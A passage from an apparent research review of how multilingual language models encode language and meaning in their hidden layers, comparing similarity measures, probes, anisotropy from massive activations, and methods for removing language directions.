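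The choice of score once led to opposite conclusions about the same model. Singh and colleagues reported in 2019 that mBERT's representations of different languages grow less similar with depth, but Muller and colleagues reported in 2021 that they grow more similar. Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, reproduced both patterns using 10,000 sentence pairs between English and each of five other languages. Similarity fell with depth only when they used PWCCA to compare the vectors of CLS, a special token at the start of the text. It rose when they changed either the score or the pooling method.

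In the first five layers, the CLS vectors had cosines close to 1 for both translations and random pairs. When Del and Fishel used these vectors to find a translation among 10,000 candidates, accuracy was almost zero, even though PWCCA had suggested the greatest similarity in these layers. Correlation rescales even tiny differences between vectors, so it can be high for reasons other than meaning. Del and Fishel recommend averaging over all tokens and using SVCCA or CKA. CKA correlates the tables of similarities within each language. Their retrieval test supports averaging more directly than it supports their choice of correlation scores.

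### English-Finnish models with and without parallel data

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Julius Leino and Jörg Tiedemann used several of these scores and both controls to test whether a model needs translated sentences in its training data to develop a shared representation. They trained four models from scratch, each with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, on 200 billion tokens of text, 80 percent English and 20 percent Finnish. Paired translations made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent of the training data. To keep the subject matter comparable, every model got 5 percent of its text from the same parallel collection.

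Leino and Tiedemann first applied PCA to 997 FLORES+ sentences in both languages. The overlap in the middle layers appeared in all four models, including the one trained without paired translations.

Next, they computed cosine similarities between 2,000 news sentences and their translations, and compared each Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones as a baseline. The average for translations rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high, and dropped sharply after layer 22. The average for random pairs rose and fell in the same layers, a sign of anisotropy, the tendency of all hidden states to point in similar directions. Translations were still more similar than random pairs, but the untrained model also showed a clear gap between the two, so shared names could account for part of the difference.

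The PWCCA results were clearer. On 20,000 sentence pairs, scores rose rapidly in the early middle layers and stayed close to 0.7 until layer 22, well above the scores for shuffled pairs and the untrained model. This supports a shared representation in all four models, and the amount of parallel data made no visible difference.

After layer 22, PWCCA fell only slightly, while cosine similarity fell sharply. The last layers probably move the two languages apart but largely preserve the correspondence between translations. Such a shift lowers cosine similarity but barely affects PWCCA.

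Leino and Tiedemann also measured how well each neuron's activation predicts the language of a sentence. The most language-specific neurons were mainly in the first and last few layers. In layers 14 and 15, close to 60 percent of neurons carried almost no information about language. Across all layers, the model without parallel data had 4,666 neurons that were fairly specific to Finnish, compared with 4,485 to 4,538 in the other three models. But the number of language-specific neurons kept growing during most of training, so Leino and Tiedemann question whether this number is a good measure of how well languages align.

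Finally, they added a vector to the hidden states to make the models continue 200 English stories in Finnish. Another language model rated the continuations from 1 to 4. Fluency was about 3.7 for all four models. Coherence with the English story was between 2.2 and 2.5, compared with 2.9 to 3.0 when the models continued a Finnish translation of the story without the added vector. The model with 5 percent parallel data had the highest coherence, but it also did best without the vector, so it may be slightly better at writing.

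Parallel data may have helped early on. In the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the model with 5 percent parallel data lost the least coherence when it switched to Finnish, and the model with none lost the most. But each amount of parallel data was tested in only one training run, so chance could explain such small differences.

The study covers only one pair of languages and small models. It tests at most 5 percent parallel data, so larger amounts might have more effect. The model trained with "0 percent" parallel data may have seen some translations, because web text often contains them by accident. The results show that a shared representation can develop without deliberately added translations, but not that it can develop without any.

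## Finding language that the plot no longer shows

Language clusters can disappear from a plot of the middle layers, as they did in Ng's, either because the differences between languages have shrunk or because another difference has grown so large that language no longer shows up in the first two principal components. Holmström and colleagues found strong evidence of the second cause in ten of the 21 models they compared. In the middle layers of those models, two components hold at least 98 percent of the variance and show nothing about language, yet a probe can identify the language almost perfectly from the remaining components.

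### A shared offset and concentrated variance

Anisotropy takes two forms that affect PCA differently. In one, all the vectors share a large common part. If that common part is the mean m, and s² is the average squared distance from it, two random vectors have a cosine of roughly:

|m|² / (|m|² + s²)

A cosine of 0.99 means that |m|² is 99 times s². Any two sentences then look nearly identical, whatever their language or content. PCA removes this offset when it subtracts the overall mean, so the offset doesn't distort the plot.

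In the other form, the variance that remains after centring is concentrated in a few directions, so subtracting the mean does not help.

The average cosine does not distinguish the two forms. Holmström and colleagues measured 0.99 both in Qwen3-8B and in OPT-6.7B, a model that Meta trained mostly on English. But they needed only two components to keep 98 percent of the variance in Qwen3-8B, and 3,477 of the 4,096 in OPT-6.7B. A study should therefore report the number of components as well as the cosine.

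### How one token can take over the variance

The concentrated variance most likely comes from a few extremely large values, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They count a coordinate of a hidden state as a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations occurred in only two coordinates, appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

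Massive activations appear on different tokens in different models. Sun and colleagues found them only on the first token in LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appear on the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B, they appear on those tokens as well as on other punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of".

These numbers barely change with the text. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Replacing them with their average values left accuracy unchanged, so the model needs them only as constants. They can account for most of the variance among tokens while carrying almost no information about a sentence's meaning or language.

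A constant creates variance when only some tokens have it. Suppose that every sentence has 25 tokens, and that 24 of them scatter around a common average at a typical distance of 1. The first token lies at distance D from that average, always in the same direction. Across all tokens, the share of the variance along that direction is about:

(D²/25) / (D²/25 + 1)

At D = 35 the share is 98 percent, and at D = 100 it is 99.8 percent. The first-token vector that Shi and colleagues measured in Qwen3-4B is easily long enough to produce shares this high. The first principal component then separates first tokens from other tokens. Since every language has first tokens, this component doesn't distinguish between languages.

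Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues proved a similar result for the tokens of a single text in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, then without centring, the strongest direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. They also tested the cause in LLaMA3-8B by deleting the one update that makes the first vector so long. Their measure of how evenly the vectors spread over different directions normally drops to 0.02 in the middle layers, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 after the deletion.

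### Four measures of sharing in 21 models

Holmström and colleagues wanted to know why measures of cross-lingual sharing disagree. They took 21 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters from five families: BLOOM, XGLM, Qwen3, SmolLM3 and, as a mostly English comparison, OPT. On the same FLORES-200 sentences in ten languages, they computed four measures at every layer:

- *CKA*, which Del and Fishel also used, compares the tables of similarities within each language.
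- *Average neuron-wise correlation* takes one coordinate at a time and checks whether it rises and falls over the same sentences in both languages. It ignores the sign of each correlation and averages over all coordinates.
- The *Gaussian-mixture measure* first reduces the tokens with PCA, keeping 98 percent of the variance. It then describes each language as a bell-shaped cloud and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
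- *Interlingual local overlap* (ILO) looks at the five nearest neighbours of each token in the full space.

Wilie and colleagues introduced ILO, which combines two numbers for each language. The bridge score B is the share of its tokens whose five neighbours include at least three other languages. The reachability score R is the share of other languages that turn up anywhere among its tokens' neighbours. ILO is their harmonic mean:

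ILO = 2BR / (B + R)

With 10,000 tokens per language, R is probably close to 1, since a single neighbour from each of the other languages is enough. If so, Qwen3-8B's peak ILO of 0.63 means that about 46 percent of tokens have such mixed neighbourhoods. If ten languages were mixed at random, that share would be 93 percent and ILO about 0.97, so even the most mixed layers of these models are far from random mixing.

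The results for five of the models show how far the measures diverge. The transfer score in the last column is each model's average result in other languages after training on tasks in English.

| Model | Components for 98% of variance | Gaussian measure | ILO | CKA | Neuron correlation | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
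| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The Gaussian measure gives XGLM-4.5B the same score as OPT, even though XGLM-4.5B transfers well to other languages and its tokens have slightly more mixed neighbourhoods than those of BLOOM-7.1B.

### What the two components leave out

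Every Qwen3 model, SmolLM3 and all the BLOOM models above 560 million parameters needed only two components at the layer where the Gaussian measure peaked. Lowering the threshold from 98 to 90 percent made no difference. The software never keeps fewer than two components, so one may have been enough, as expected from the example with one distant token.

Holmström and colleagues looked for the missing language information by training three probes at each layer to identify the language. One used the full hidden state, one used only the components that hold 98 percent of the variance, and one used only the remainder. In the affected layers, the probe on the main components did no better than the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten languages, while the probe on the remainder reached 96 to 99 percent. The affected layers were 7 to 19 in BLOOM-7.1B, 1 to 28 in SmolLM3, and 19 to 23 consecutive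 layers in Qwen3, depending on the model's size.

The comparison is uneven because, in Qwen3-8B, the main components have two directions and the remainder has 4,094. Two directions could never separate ten languages perfectly, but even a weak language difference in them would have lifted the probe above chance. Its failure is therefore evidence that those two directions carry little information about language.

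In OPT and XGLM, where the variance is spread over hundreds or thousands of components, the main components kept the language information. The probe on the full hidden state scored at least 96 percent at every layer of every model.

Holmström and colleagues describe language as "relocated" to the directions that PCA discards, which suggests that the model reorganised its languages. The probes do not show that anything moved. If a huge first-token vector appears at layer 7, it multiplies the total variance, so language can stay where it was and still drop out of the components that explain the top 98 percent of that variance. Tracking the language directions from one layer to the next would show whether they moved.

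### The Gaussian-mixture measure

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, designed the Gaussian-mixture measure to test whether a model processes other languages through a dominant one such as English. They applied it to mGPT and BLOOM-1.7B, using 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages. The clouds matched the true languages well in the first layers, much less well in the middle layers (3 to 14 in mGPT and 5 to 18 in BLOOM), and better again near the output. They concluded that the middle layers form shared, language-agnostic representations.

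The probe results cast doubt on this use of the measure. If PCA has already removed the language information, the clouds of all languages lie on top of each other, and chance decides which one a token fits best. With ten languages, a token would fit another language's cloud best nine times out of ten, giving a score of 0.90. Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3 score almost exactly that, so their near-maximal "sharing" is what the measure gives once the language information is gone.

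The criticism applies less strongly to Shani and Basirat's figures. Over the middle layers as a whole, most words in both models still fitted their own language's cloud best, whereas only about one in nine would have done so if PCA had discarded all the language information. Their main finding, that no single language absorbs the others, also does not depend on high scores. However, a drop in the match between clouds and languages does not necessarily mean that the model has merged its languages.

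Using sentences instead of tokens can also reverse the conclusion. Holmström and colleagues also calculated the Gaussian measure from sentence averages, and the score for every BLOOM model fell to zero at all layers. Averaging dilutes the first token, so the components that PCA keeps may again carry information about language.

### Which measure predicts transfer

A measure of sharing should relate to how the model behaves, so Holmström and colleagues trained each model further on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it in up to nine other languages. They used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking on each measure with their ranking on this transfer score.

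| Measure | Correlation with transfer | After controlling for model size | Tasks with a reliable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 |
| Neuron correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 |
| Gaussian measure | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 |

Much of this could reflect differences between model families, since Qwen3 had far more training data than OPT and does better at nearly everything. When Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores only within each family, only ILO's correlation was clearly stronger than chance (p = 0.014). Without OPT, ILO's overall correlation fell to 0.78.

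At least one model, XGLM-7.5B, is a clear exception. It has the lowest peak ILO of the five XGLM models (0.24) but the highest transfer score (0.60). The correlation of 0.90 across 21 models from five families supports ILO as the best of these four measures, but does not show how well it would rank models from a new family.

ILO also does not test whether a token's neighbours mean the same thing. A comma surrounded by commas from four other languages counts as fully mixed, and so does a name spelled the same everywhere. All four measures correlate somewhat with the amount of vocabulary the languages share in the tokeniser (0.33 to 0.41). ILO is good evidence that languages mix locally, but testing for shared meaning also requires another measure, such as translation retrieval.

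CKA first subtracts the mean of every coordinate, so a constant offset cannot affect it. Its failure therefore needs a different explanation from Holmström and colleagues' suggestion that a common direction inflates it. The long first-token vector could still affect CKA, because it makes sentence averages vary with sentence length, and translations tend to match in length. In the models with concentrated variance, CKA may largely be detecting this similarity in length.

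### Why another study found more dimensions in the middle

Tezuka and Inoue (2025) found the opposite pattern in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*. They counted how many directions were needed to explain 95 percent of the variation in LLaMA3-8B's hidden states, and found relatively few near the input and output and many more in the middle. They also studied Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse. Taken at face value, their results suggest that the middle layers expand the hidden states, whereas the other study suggests that they compress them.

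Tezuka and Inoue used different models, analysed each language separately instead of pooling them, and kept only the final token from each of 1,000 questions per language.

Analysing each language separately cannot explain much. Pooling ten languages adds at most nine directions, the ones that separate the language means. Pooling could make two components dominate only if those components separated languages, and the probes detected no language information in them. The tokens within each language must therefore be just as concentrated as the pooled tokens.

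The choice of token can explain the difference. When all tokens are pooled, the contrast between first tokens and the rest dominates the variance. A set of final tokens contains no first tokens, so this contrast is absent. The best evidence comes from LLaMA3-8B, for which both results exist. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues included every token and found nearly all the variance along one direction in the middle layers, while Tezuka and Inoue used final tokens and found many directions. The comparison is imperfect because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues analysed one text at a time.

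Final tokens may also explain why the first layers looked so simple. Near the input, a token's hidden state depends mostly on the token itself, and questions end in a small number of ways. Japanese and Korean questions often end in a fixed particle or verb ending, and these languages had the fewest directions in the early layers. If so, the number of directions increases towards the middle layers partly because the final token's hidden state incorporates more information from the rest of the question.

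Using the final token does not always avoid massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that Mistral-7B, when run without a start marker, has them on the first full stop, which is often the last token in a one-sentence input. Adding the marker moves them to the beginning of the input.

The token explanation is therefore likely but untested. Researchers could test it with little effort by taking one model and one set of sentences and counting the components for all tokens, for all tokens except the first, and for final tokens only, both within each language and across the pool. If the count in the middle of Qwen3-8B jumps from two to hundreds when the first token is excluded, the two studies' results are consistent.

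The first token can't explain all the mixing that researchers see in plots. Tezuka and Inoue used final tokens for their PCA plots too, and the languages still moved together in the middle layers, although Japanese and Korean stayed partly apart.

### Language probes in other models

Probes can also identify the language in nearly every layer of other models. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes on the final token of English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese sentences in six models. They report an average accuracy of 99.8 percent for their linear probes, but the model averages in their results table range from 85.5 percent for GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. All are far above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

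Accuracy was near chance on the starting vectors and jumped by an average of 76 points after the first layer. Kim and Lee suggest that separating languages is inherent in the architecture. A simpler reading is that the final token's starting vector depends only on that token, which is often a full stop, and that the first layer adds information from the words before it.

In GPT-OSS-20B, a small neural network scored 89.9 percent and the linear probe 85.5 percent. In the other five models, the two scores were within half a point. A low score from a linear probe can therefore mean that the language information has a more complicated form, and checking this with a second kind of probe takes little extra work.

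*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a study of steering models towards a chosen language, reports probe accuracy above 99 percent from layer 14 onwards in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and interprets this as a sign that language-specific information is concentrated in the later layers. Kim and Lee had already reached 99.8 percent after the first layer of the model's base version, using fewer languages and vectors computed from whole sentences. The layer at which a probe first succeeds depends on the difficulty of its task, so it is a poor indicator of where language information first appears.

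### Martins and Dunn's case for language everywhere

Martins and Dunn draw a stronger conclusion than any of these studies. They write that language remains "the major factor organizing the embedding space" of Llama 3.2 1B, even when content is held constant. Their evidence is mainly the two results described in the first section. About 99 percent of parallel sentences lay nearest to their own language's mean at layers 1, 8 and 16, and a probe could tell about 200 languages apart.

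The probe result is impressive, since guessing among 200 languages would be right about 0.5 percent of the time. However, the sentences in this test were not translations of each other. They came from news sites, Wikipedia and religious texts, with 5,000 per language, so the probe may have gained some accuracy from differences in subject matter. Either way, the result shows that language can be recovered from the hidden states, whereas the conclusion is about whether language or concept dominates them.

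Their plots also cannot show whether language or content matters more. Each of the three axes is a sentence's distance from one language's mean, so the plots show only how sentences differ in those distances. Portuguese, Spanish and French would form separate clouds even if content were far more important, because translations can appear close together only if they have similar distances to all three means.

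The nearest-mean result has a similar weakness, which the paper's wording obscures. In one passage, Martins and Dunn say that a Portuguese sentence belongs to the Portuguese cluster if it is closer to random Portuguese sentences than to its translations, which would be a test of dominance. But the method they define and the results they report use distances to the language means.

The first section showed that sentences can lie nearest to their own language's mean even when content accounts for most of the variance. A second example with two languages shows how small the language difference can be. Suppose language accounts for 5 percent of the variance and content for the other 95 percent. Content varies evenly over 100 directions, including the axis along which the languages differ, so it can push a sentence towards the wrong language.

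If the total variance is 1, the two language means lie at ±√0.05 on the language axis, or about ±0.224. Content adds a variance of 0.95/100 = 0.0095 along that axis, a standard deviation of 0.097. A sentence ends up nearer the wrong mean only if its content shifts it by more than 0.224 towards that mean. That is 2.3 standard deviations, so for normally distributed content it happens to about 1 sentence in 100.

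| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentences nearest to their own language's mean | 98.9% |
| Squared distance to the translation | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Average squared distance to another sentence in the same language | 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 |

Nearest-mean accuracy matches the figure that Martins and Dunn report. But the squared distance from a sentence to its translation is about a tenth of the squared distance to an unrelated sentence in the same language, so the vectors group by meaning when compared by distance.

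By any comparison of distances, these vectors group by meaning.

The effect is stronger when content spreads over more directions. With 1,000 directions, language differences making up only 0.5 percent of the variance would be enough to produce the same 99 percent. The vectors in Llama 3.2 1B have 2,048 numbers, so content could spread over that many directions. The example does not show that language accounts for little of the variance in that model, since 99 percent is equally compatible with a share of 5 percent and one of 95 percent. Martins and Dunn could measure the share using the parallel sentences they already have.

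Another of their experiments suggests that the means capture more than language. They placed a clearly Portuguese sentence before each of 70 ambiguous news sentences. At layers 1 and 8, all 70 lay nearest to the Portuguese mean from the parliamentary speeches. At layer 16, only 3 percent did, and 97 percent lay nearest to the French mean. Something other than language, perhaps the type or length of the text, placed these Portuguese strings nearer to the French mean, although parliamentary sentences scored 99 percent at the same layer. Anyone who uses language means should test them on a second kind of text.

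### Looking past the first two components

The first remedy is to report how much variance each component holds. A plot whose axes hold 97 and 1 percent of the variance effectively shows only one direction, and the caption should state this. On a language-by-sentence grid, researchers can also split the variance within each component into language, content and remainder, as they would for the full vectors. Listing the results for the first 20 components shows where language appears, even if that is not until the seventh.

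The next step is to plot later components, such as the third against the fourth. If language clusters appear there, the languages looked mixed on the first two axes only because the components that separate them explain less variance. Repeating the analysis on the same vectors without the first token also tests whether that token produces the dominant component, which should shrink sharply if it does.

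Researchers can also remove the dominant directions. If w₁ to w_k are the first k components, each of length 1, and m is the overall mean, the remainder of a vector x is:

x′ = (x − m) − Σ [wᵢ · (x − m)] wᵢ, summed over i = 1 to k

Suppose the first component holds 98 percent of the variance and reflects only sentence length, while language and content each hold 0.8 percent and the remainder of the additive equation holds 0.4. Language looks negligible at 0.8 percent of the total, but it accounts for 40 percent of the variance left after the first component is removed, even though the differences between languages have not changed. Both figures are correct, and a study should report both.

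Removing components blindly can remove what researchers are trying to study. In the example with language at 5 percent, the language axis has a variance of 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595, and every other direction has 0.0095. Language therefore defines the first component, and removing that component would remove the whole difference between the languages. Researchers should check what a component contains before discarding it, and repeat the analysis with one, two and five components removed.

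Standardising each coordinate is an alternative when massive activations cause the problem, because these occupy only a few coordinates. Dividing by the standard deviation gives those coordinates the same weight as the others, but it also enlarges coordinates that barely vary, so it can magnify noise.

The last step is to probe the remainder for language. A fair test compares equal numbers of directions, such as the first two components with the next two, as well as the main components with everything else. All translations of a sentence should go in the same split, training or test, and a probe trained on shuffled language labels should perform at chance. If the probe trained on the true labels succeeds, language is recoverable from the remainder. Measuring the distances between translations and between sentences in the same language again in x′ shows whether language is also dominant there.

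## Separating the language part from the content part

If each sentence vector is the sum of a language part and a content part, removing the language part should bring translations close together, even in layers where language dominated the distances. Researchers remove it by subtracting each language's mean, by finding and removing the axes that separate languages, or by projecting out the directions that language classifiers rely on. Each procedure makes languages less distinct in a plot almost by definition, so evidence that the two parts are separable has to come from new data and a measure of content.

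### Subtracting each language's mean

The simplest procedure subtracts the language mean from every sentence vector in that language:

x′(l, c) = x(l, c) − mean(l) = v(c) + r(l, c)

If the sentences are parallel across languages, subtracting each language's mean hidden state removes only what that language adds equally to every sentence, leaving the content part v(c) and the remainder r(l, c). Otherwise, it also removes some content.

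Subtracting each language's mean from its vectors removes language clusters however the model organises meaning. Every language mean becomes zero, so language's share of the variance does too. The vectors of each language also add up to zero, so the cosines between its C sentences must average −1/(C − 1) if the vectors are equally long. For a grid with eight sentences per language, like Ng's, that is about −0.14. In pure noise, the cosines between translations would average about zero, so translations would look more similar than sentences in the same language. Computing the means on one set of sentences and subtracting them from another set avoids this problem.

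### Basic words in 135 languages

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) compared centring on the overall mean with centring on each language's own mean. It used the encoder of a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, and 101 words from the Swadesh list, a set of basic concepts such as "water" and "night" that linguists use to compare languages. Each word had one vector in each of 135 languages, for a total of 13,635.

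When each word entered the model on its own, concept accounted for 44.7 percent of the variance and language for 25.7 percent, with 29.6 percent left over. On a grid of this size, concept and language would each account for about 1 percent or less by chance. Mathewson then divided the average cosine distance between concepts by the average distance between translations. This ratio is about 1 when the concept labels are shuffled.

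| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| No centring | 1.15 |
| Subtracting the overall mean | 1.76 |
| Subtracting each language's mean | 2.46 |

Subtracting the overall mean produces almost half of the improvement, although it only moves the origin, which changes the cosines between vectors but not the distances. Subtracting each language's mean also brings translations closer together.

The variance shares largely predict this gain, so the higher score adds little to them. Translations share only the content part, so their cosine should be about 0.447 after overall centring and 44.7/(44.7 + 29.6), or about 0.60, after the language part is removed. These cosines correspond to distances of 0.55 and 0.40, and Mathewson measured 0.57 and 0.41. The score rose just as clearly, from 1.15 to 2.60, for pairs of languages with different scripts. This result is more informative because it shows that shared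 spelling cannot explain the gain.

The input format affected the results almost as much as the centring did. When Mathewson put each word into the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", language's share of the variance fell from 25.7 to 3.8 percent, and the score was 2.25 before centring. Anyone who tested only words in English sentences would conclude that language hardly affects this model's vectors.

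### Similar subspaces around different means

If languages differ mainly by a constant shift, their vectors should vary along similar directions once the means are out of the way. Chang and colleagues tested this in 2022 with XLM-R and web text in 88 languages, using about 262,000 tokens for nearly every language. For each language A, they computed the mean μ_A and the directions of greatest variance, which form the columns of a matrix V_A. The median language needed 335 of the 768 available directions. They then replaced the hidden states with their projections onto these directions:

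Proj_A(x) = V_A V_Aᵀ (x − μ_A) + μ_A

Chang and colleagues measured how well the model could still predict missing words after they projected its hidden states for language A onto a subspace. Projecting onto A's own subspace did little harm, while projecting onto another language's subspace did much more. But when they shifted the other language's subspace to pass through A's mean, μ_A, predictions in the middle layers were only moderately worse than with A's own subspace, so most of the harm had come from the wrong mean rather than the wrong directions.

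They also compared the covariance matrices K_A and K_B of two languages directly:

distance = √(Σ log² λᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K_A⁻¹K_B, and the distance is zero if both languages vary equally in every direction. For scale, Chang and colleagues calculated how far they would have to rotate or stretch one language's subspace to produce the same distance. In layers 6 to 11, this was on average a rotation of less than 5 degrees, or a stretch by a factor of less than 1.6.

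The subspaces are similar but not interchangeable, because even a 5-degree difference can have a large effect. If one direction has 1,000 times the variance of another, rotating the pair by 5 degrees makes the variance along the weaker direction more than eight times as large.

The language means affect which language the model predicts. Chang and colleagues shifted hidden states from language A by μ_B − μ_A and set them to μ_B along all directions outside B's subspace. The share of predicted tokens from B's vocabulary rose from 10 to 47 percent, and the share from A's fell from 75 to 21 percent. The initial 10 percent comes from words that the two vocabularies share. These figures are averages over interventions on one layer at a time. Either step alone had a smaller effect.

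The researchers counted which vocabulary a token belonged to, not whether it was a correct translation, so these figures do not show that the content survived. A shift from English to French that produced random French words would have scored equally well. The next section covers experiments that check the meaning as well as the language by patching concepts from one run into another.

### Language-sensitive and language-neutral axes

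To find the axes that separate languages, Chang and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for the direction w that maximises this ratio:

J(w) = (wᵀ B w) / (wᵀ W w)

B is the covariance of the language means, and W is the average covariance within languages. Unlike PCA, LDA can find a language axis that holds very little of the variance, so clear clusters on an LDA plot show that language is recoverable, but not that it is dominant. LDA assumes that all languages have a similar spread around their means. It also needs a lot of data, because with more dimensions than sentences it can perfectly separate even random labels. Chang and colleagues had 4,000 tokens per language in 768 dimensions, but with a grid of 800 sentences in 4,096 dimensions, the separation would need to be tested on held-out sentences.

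Along the first two axes, the languages clustered loosely by family in the middle layers, and more by script in the early layers and the last layer. Axes fitted at layer 8 gave almost the same arrangement of languages for layers 5 to 9, so the languages remain separated along the same directions through these layers.

LDA also works with labels other than language. When Chang and colleagues used a token's position in the text as the label, the tokens formed curves, rings and spirals, and one could read a token's position from these shapes without knowing its language. They call the axes LDA found this way language-neutral. XLM-R receives positions in the same form for every language, so this result mainly shows that later layers preserve them. Part of speech is a harder test because nothing in the input marks a word as a noun or a verb. Nouns, verbs and adjectives still formed the same groups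 across languages, on axes that stayed stable from layer 1 to layer 10.

The axes for language, position and part of speech were often at right angles to each other, as the stricter form of the additive picture requires. However, two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically within about 2 degrees of a right angle, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain their result.

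They also point out that the web texts were not translations, so the language axes probably include differences in topic. Of the 88 languages, 52 were Indo-European, two were African and none was Native American, so the sample may make languages look more alike than they are.

### Projecting out what classifiers use

An older approach, iterative nullspace projection, starts from a linear classifier that identifies the language. Researchers remove the directions the classifier uses, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything removed, the result is:

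x′ = x − U Uᵀ x

The method is named after the nullspace, the set of vectors that don't affect the output of any of these classifiers. It assumes that linear classifiers can detect all the language information.

In 2020, *It's not Greek to mBERT* applied 20 rounds of this method to word vectors from TED talks in 15 languages. It sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were languages and calculated the V-measure, which is 100 percent when clusters and languages match perfectly.

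| Vectors | Original | Only the language directions | Language directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 35.5% | 61.8% | 11.5% |
| Last layer | 80.5% | 90.4% | 11.4% |

If each classifier has one weight vector per language, 20 rounds can remove up to 300 of mBERT's 768 directions, so the projection could easily have damaged meaning too. To check, the researchers had the model predict words from the altered vectors of 6,000 English tokens. The English share of the top 50 predictions fell from 76.7 to 32.5 percent, while the average similarity in meaning between the original word and the top ten predictions fell only from 0.471 to 0.438. This is reassuring, but without a similarity figure for unrelated words, it is hard to say how much meaning 0.438 represents.

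The same study translated words by replacing the source language's mean vector with the target language's. The correct translation was among the ten nearest words in 46.3 percent of cases, compared with 24.4 percent without the swap. When the researchers prompted mBERT to fill in the translation, the figure was 70.3 percent. A constant shift therefore captures only part of mBERT's ability to translate words.

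### What survives the removal

A classifier trained before researchers remove the language directions cannot reliably show whether language information is gone, because it relies on the directions they removed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) estimated ten language directions from 7,500 mathematics problems in 11 languages, then removed them from four models' hidden states for a different set of problems. In three of the models, the accuracy of a classifier trained before the removal fell to between 24 and 36 percent. A classifier trained afterwards still identified the language more than 99.7 percent of the time.

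The ten directions missed much of the difference between languages. In the layers where they captured the least, they accounted for 24 to 45 percent of the difference between translations. For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a related method captured 48 percent with ten directions and 74 percent with 100.

The old probe's accuracy also fell substantially in the same three models when Punglia and colleagues removed high-variance directions found without language labels, so its failure was not specific to language. Removing random directions had no effect. A study that removes language information should include both controls.

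Methods for removing language information should be tested on held-out languages as well as held-out sentences. In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) used LEACE, which changes the vectors as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from identifying the language in the data used for fitting. They fitted it on 12 languages and used PCA and t-SNE to plot Llama-3.1-8B's representations of FLORES+ sentences. The 12 languages mixed, but six languages left out of the fitting still clustered to some extent.

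How much content remains needs to be measured separately, since setting every vector to zero would also remove all language information. Retrieving translations of held-out sentences is a suitable test. If removing the language part worked as intended, retrieval among candidates in all languages should improve.

Researchers who remove language directions while a model is writing also need to check which language it answers in. In Qwen2.5-7B, the setting with the highest accuracy raised the share of correct answers to mathematics problems from 62.8 to 65.8 percent. But the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8 to 80.6 percent, and the share that were both correct and in that language fell from 62.6 to 53.8 percent. Removing only one direction raised the combined share slightly, from 62.6 to 64.2 percent. Punglia and colleagues also obtained similar accuracy gains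 without changing the hidden states, by switching the worked examples in the prompt to English or Chinese. A higher score after removing language directions is therefore weak evidence that language was interfering with reasoning.

### Language directions and language families

If each language adds its own constant vector, the arrangement of those vectors may reflect how languages are related. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, found in three generative models that language directions are largely separable and yet arranged by family. They took four Germanic and four Romance languages, which form 28 pairs, and estimated a direction for each pair from translated words. For this they used the output vectors, which the model compares with its last hidden state to score each possible next token. They measured the overlap between two directions with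 an inner product that gives less weight to directions in which output vectors vary a lot:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

Here Σ is the covariance of the output vectors. Directions for pairs with no language in common, such as English–French and German–Spanish, were mostly close to perpendicular. They overlapped more where languages were related.

These two findings are closely connected. If a, b, c and d are the language parts of four languages, the overlap between the first pair and the second is:

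⟨a − b, c − d⟩ = ½ (|a − d|² + |b − c|² − |a − c|² − |b − d|²)

The overlap is zero if all four languages are equally far apart. If a and c are Spanish and Portuguese, and b and d are German and Dutch, the two subtracted distances are small and the overlap is positive. Near-right angles mean the languages are almost equally far apart, and the exceptions show which languages are closer. Marinov and colleagues also report that the four languages of each family form a tetrahedron. Nearly any four points do, so the informative result is that more closely related languages lie nearer to each other.

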